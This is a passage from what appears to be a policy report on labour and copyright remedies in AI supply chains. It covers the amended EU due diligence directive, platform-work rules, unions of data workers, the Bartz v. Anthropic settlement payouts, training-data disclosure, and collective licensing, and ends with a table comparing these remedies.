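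Compliance with the law, measures of physical safety and workers' awareness of hazards all improved. Boudreau found no negative effect on wages, employment or labour productivity. But the benefits came mostly from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs, perhaps because the committees raised hopes that managers did not meet.

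Random assignment makes this the most reliable of the factory studies, although 84 factories in one industry is a fairly small sample. The study tested private enforcement of a public law, so it doesn't show that private rules can replace law. A group of AI developers could try something similar by requiring vendors to set up committees to address disturbing content, unpaid time and fear of reprisals. They would also need to help the worst-run vendors improve their management, or those vendors' workers might gain nothing.

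### Europe's due diligence duty

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, passed in 2024, requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains and to deal with what they find. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* weakened the 2024 directive before it took effect. ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* describes the changes to fines and liability.

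| | As passed in 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Ceiling on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Liability to victims | A common EU rule | Left to national law |
| Routine review of the company's measures | Every year | Every five years |

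Member states have until July 2028 to pass the laws the directive requires, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029. Companies from outside the EU are covered if their EU turnover is high enough, regardless of how many people they employ. The largest technology companies should be covered, but a smaller AI developer may not be. A company with turnover of €1.5 billion would face a maximum fine of €45 million.

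Under the amended directive, a company first identifies the parts of its business where serious harm is most likely, using only reasonably available information, and then investigates those parts in depth. It can ask a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it can't reasonably get that information elsewhere. Sama's East African operation, with about 3,300 workers, would have been below that limit. A published assessment of a vendor could therefore become more useful to the vendor's clients, who would have to consult such sources before sending it a questionnaire.

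If a company can't fix an abuse, it may have to suspend the business relationship as a last resort. It must first consider whether suspension would do much more harm than the abuse, and if it suspends, it must give reasonable notice and try to limit the damage. These safeguards apply to suspensions over unresolved abuses, so they don't clearly protect workers when a client drops a vendor for commercial reasons. Whether they covered Meta's departure from Sama would have depended largely on Meta's reasons for leaving, stated or unstated.

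Removing the common liability rule makes it harder to predict what victims can recover. Member states can still create civil liability and make sure victims can bring claims in European courts, and Rühl (2026) argues in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* that they should. Where national law holds a company liable, the directive still entitles victims to full compensation, but a union or charity no longer has an EU-wide right to sue on their behalf.

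Enforcement also needs preparation. Loyens & Loeff's *ACM Gives The Green Light To The Dutch CSDDD Implementation* (2026) reports that the Dutch competition and consumer authority, which will supervise companies in the Netherlands, considers the Dutch law implementing the CSDDD workable if it gets clarity about which foreign companies it supervises, specific EU guidance at least a year in advance, freedom to concentrate on the worst cases, and a working network of European supervisors by January 2028. The authority also expects to need more money quickly if too many complaints arrive. It plans to judge whether companies are making progress, which should be more useful than counting their policies but will take more work.

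### Platform standards and unions

Many data workers are freelancers, so minimum wages and rules on safety committees may not cover them. In 2025 the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency, decided that its planned standards on platform work should include a binding convention. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification, so this one has not had time to affect pay.

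The EU's Platform Work Directive, which gave member states until December 2026 to put it into national law, makes it easier for platform workers to prove they are employees. It covers only work done inside the EU, so an annotator in Kenya gains nothing from it, even if the client is in Paris. A client could respond to the directive by sending more work to Kenya.

Organising has produced some results, but researchers have not measured them the way Harrison and Scorse measured campaigns. More than 150 people who had moderated or labelled content for products including Facebook and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi in 2023 to form a union. The clearest gain was in the United States, where Appen's workers on Google's AI won their raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google ended the contract about a year later.

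A worker who worked 20 hours a week for a year after that raise would have earned an extra $4,680. If the job then disappeared, the gain would replace about 16 weeks of lost pay. Workers who quickly found similar work came out well ahead, and those who didn't may have ended up worse off. A union that represented workers at several vendors would have more bargaining power, because the client couldn't avoid a higher wage by switching among those vendors.

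### What Anthropic paid for

Liability has produced far more in payments than any certificate for training data. Three authors sued the AI developer Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, ended in a $1.5 billion class action settlement, which a federal judge approved on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers 482,460 works, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that owners claimed payment for 440,490 of them, or 91.3 percent. By some estimates, fewer than 10 percent of those eligible usually take part in a class action.

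The judge awarded the lawyers about $101.56 million, just under 7 percent of the fund, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). They originally asked for $300 million. Dividing the rest among the claimed works gives about $3,175 each, before interest and administrative costs. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November, at about 70 percent of the final amount. The novelist Courtney Milan then said hers had arrived and the first instalment was about $2,200 per work (Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026)).

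Authors often have to share that money with their publishers. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that the default for general books and university press titles is an equal split, which would give an author about $1,600. Educational books have no automatic split. *Accord Anthropic* (Gary, 2026) describes complaints, collected by an association of textbook authors, that some publishers are claiming 85 to 95 percent, which would leave a textbook author about $160 to $475. These authors say their contracts are too old to mention AI, and a dispute over such a sum can easily cost more than the sum itself.

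Other authors will receive more than the default share of the settlement because Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons and owns the copyright in many of its novels, plans to give its share to the writers. James Lowder, one of those writers, said the company was giving up its entire share after months of discussions with authors (Wargamer's *Wizards of the Coast shares AI copyright settlement money with D&D's authors* (2026)).

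If the payment for every work were split equally, authors would receive about 47 percent of what Anthropic paid, roughly twice the share that musicians get from a successful LANDR licence. Court supervision probably explains part of the difference. The judge could see the whole fund, cut the lawyers' fees and withhold a tenth of those fees until the lawyers account for the payments, whereas most licensing deals are secret.

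The settlement rests on a narrow ruling. In June 2025 an earlier judge in the case found that training on books was "exceedingly transformative" and protected by fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), by the law firm Sher Tremonte, explains that the judge did not decide whether a developer may pirate books purely for training. Anthropic told the court that it had not used either pirate collection to train a commercially released model. A certificate covering only what a model trained on would therefore not have caught the conduct that led to the settlement.

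The ruling gives developers a stronger reason to buy books than to license them. HarperCollins charged $5,000 per book for a training licence. At $20 a copy, buying all the works in the settlement would have cost about $9.6 million, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic paid. Authors would have earned a small royalty on each new copy and nothing on second-hand ones. A developer that trusts this ruling needs proof of purchase more than Fairly Trained's certificate, though licences still offer some protection because other courts may disagree about fair use.

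The settlement covers Anthropic's copying up to 25 August 2025 and gives the company no licence for future training. Authors can still sue over what its models produce. Owners of works outside the settlement can bring their own cases, and some already have (Authors Alliance, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval*, 2026). Only 350 claimants opted out, withdrawing 1,802 works (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). They gave up about $3,000 per work for a chance at up to $150,000, the legal maximum, and risked getting nothing.

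The lawsuit against Anthropic was a slow and expensive way to enforce the law. The court credited more than 34,000 hours of lawyers' time, about 17 years of full-time work for one person. *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* (Berg, 2026) reports that two law firms left out of the fee award have appealed. The settlement payments are a measured result, but their effect on how other developers get their data is still guesswork. Anthropic could certainly afford the payments, since it raised about $93.5 billion when it went public, according to Infobae, some 60 times the size of the settlement.

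### Disclosure and collective licences

Authors can sue only if they have some reason to think a developer copied their work. To help them, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template, from 2025, developers list the main datasets and, for data scraped from the web, the most heavily used tenth of internet domains. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. A newspaper might find its website on the list, but a novelist whose book was on a pirate site would not learn whether the developer had taken that book.

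The rule took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on sale when it took effect. Blankvoort and colleagues had found no summaries from the leading developers by March 2026. No study has measured whether the summaries lead to more licences, better data or higher payments. The summaries could even reduce payments if developers that fear lawsuits use less material from identifiable owners.

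A collective licence lets developers pay one organisation for the work of many creators. A statutory licence goes further, because the law gives users permission and sets a way to fix the price, so creators can't refuse. Music provides a long-running example. When an internet radio service in the United States plays a recording under the statutory licence, the law divides the royalty as follows:

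- 50 percent to the owner of the recording, often a record label
- 45 percent to the featured artist
- 5 percent to funds for session musicians and backing singers

The artist's share doesn't pass through the label, so the label can't keep it. Out of $1 million in royalties, performers receive $500,000 before administrative costs. Under LANDR's terms in the earlier example, artists with no advance would receive $225,000 of the same amount.

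A royalty for AI training would be harder to divide, because a developer has no equivalent of a radio service's play counts. Paying the same amount for every work would have the same drawbacks as LANDR's payment by track count. Setting the royalty as a percentage of the developer's revenue would avoid the need to price each licence, but the organisation would still have to decide how to divide the money.

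A statutory licence would also change what certification means. Fairly Trained accepts data that rights holders have supplied by contract, but a statutory licence involves no such contract, so a developer could pay every musician the legal rate and still fail to qualify under the published rules. Fairly Trained would have to decide whether to certify developers that pay musicians without getting their consent.

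### Where the law creates demand for certificates

Some laws make certificates more valuable. The EU has restricted environmental marketing and sustainability labels on consumer products since 27 September 2026, as Mayer Brown's *The EU Directive On Empowering Consumers For The Green Transition* (2026) explains. A sustainability label must now come from a public authority or rest on a certification scheme, so a company can't simply design its own. The rules also cover labels about social conditions, so a company that put a badge for well-paid annotators on its chatbot would probably need a certifier. They don't generally apply to sales between businesses, which is how most data work is sold, and some member states missed the deadline for adopting them.

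The amended due diligence directive also lets companies use independent reports and industry schemes as evidence, but a company that used an outside certifier can still be liable under national law. This limit is sensible because complete immunity would lead developers to look for the most lenient certifier. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of a €45 million penalty, and an honest inspection would help it fix enough problems to lower the chance to 6 percent. The inspection is worth €1.8 million to the developer. A certificate that gave complete immunity would be worth €4.5 million, even if the inspection led to no fixes.

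Wage floors make wage certification less useful where inspectors enforce them well. A buyer learns little from a certificate requiring $8 an hour if every employer already pays $8 by law. The certificate is still useful where labour inspectors rarely visit, or if it covers freelancers whom the law leaves out. An effective law on data centre security would likewise remove most of the reason to pay extra for a certified data centre, although operators would still need outside assessors to prove that they complied.

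The table rates the evidence by how well researchers have measured the results and how closely the setting resembles AI supply chains.

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Who pays | Who gains | Coverage | Enforcement burden | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Hidden quality | Suppliers or developers | Certifiers, some suppliers and their buyers | Companies that choose to join | Moderate; honest audits cost more | Good for coffee, weak for AI inputs |
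| Wage floors | Monopsony | Employers, and workers who lose jobs if the floor is too high | Low-paid workers who keep their jobs | Usually employees in one country | Moderate; inspectors must check hours as well as pay | Good for ordinary jobs, little for data work |
| Due diligence | Hidden abuse and buyers' power over suppliers | Large companies and possibly their suppliers | Workers, if buyers fund the improvements | Very large companies in the EU market, from 2029 | High; supply chains cross many borders | Law untested; mixed results from buyers' own rules |
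| Liability | Harm to creators and others outside the sale | The company at fault | Successful claimants and their lawyers | Past conduct that victims can prove | High; years of litigation | Strong on who was paid in *Bartz*, weak on deterrence |
| Disclosure | Hidden provenance | Developers | Creators and regulators able to use the information | General-purpose models on the EU market | Moderate; omissions are hard to detect | Weak; a few good summaries, no measured effect on pay |
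| Collective licensing | Creators' weak bargaining power | Developers, and perhaps their customers | Creators and the organisations that represent them | Members, or all creators under a statutory licence | High if payment depends on use | Long record in music, little for AI training |
| Government approval | Theft and misuse that harm the public | Operators and taxpayers | Approved operators, and the public if security improves | Operators that need restricted chips | High; officials must inspect sites and trace customers | Weak; no known participants in the data centre programme |
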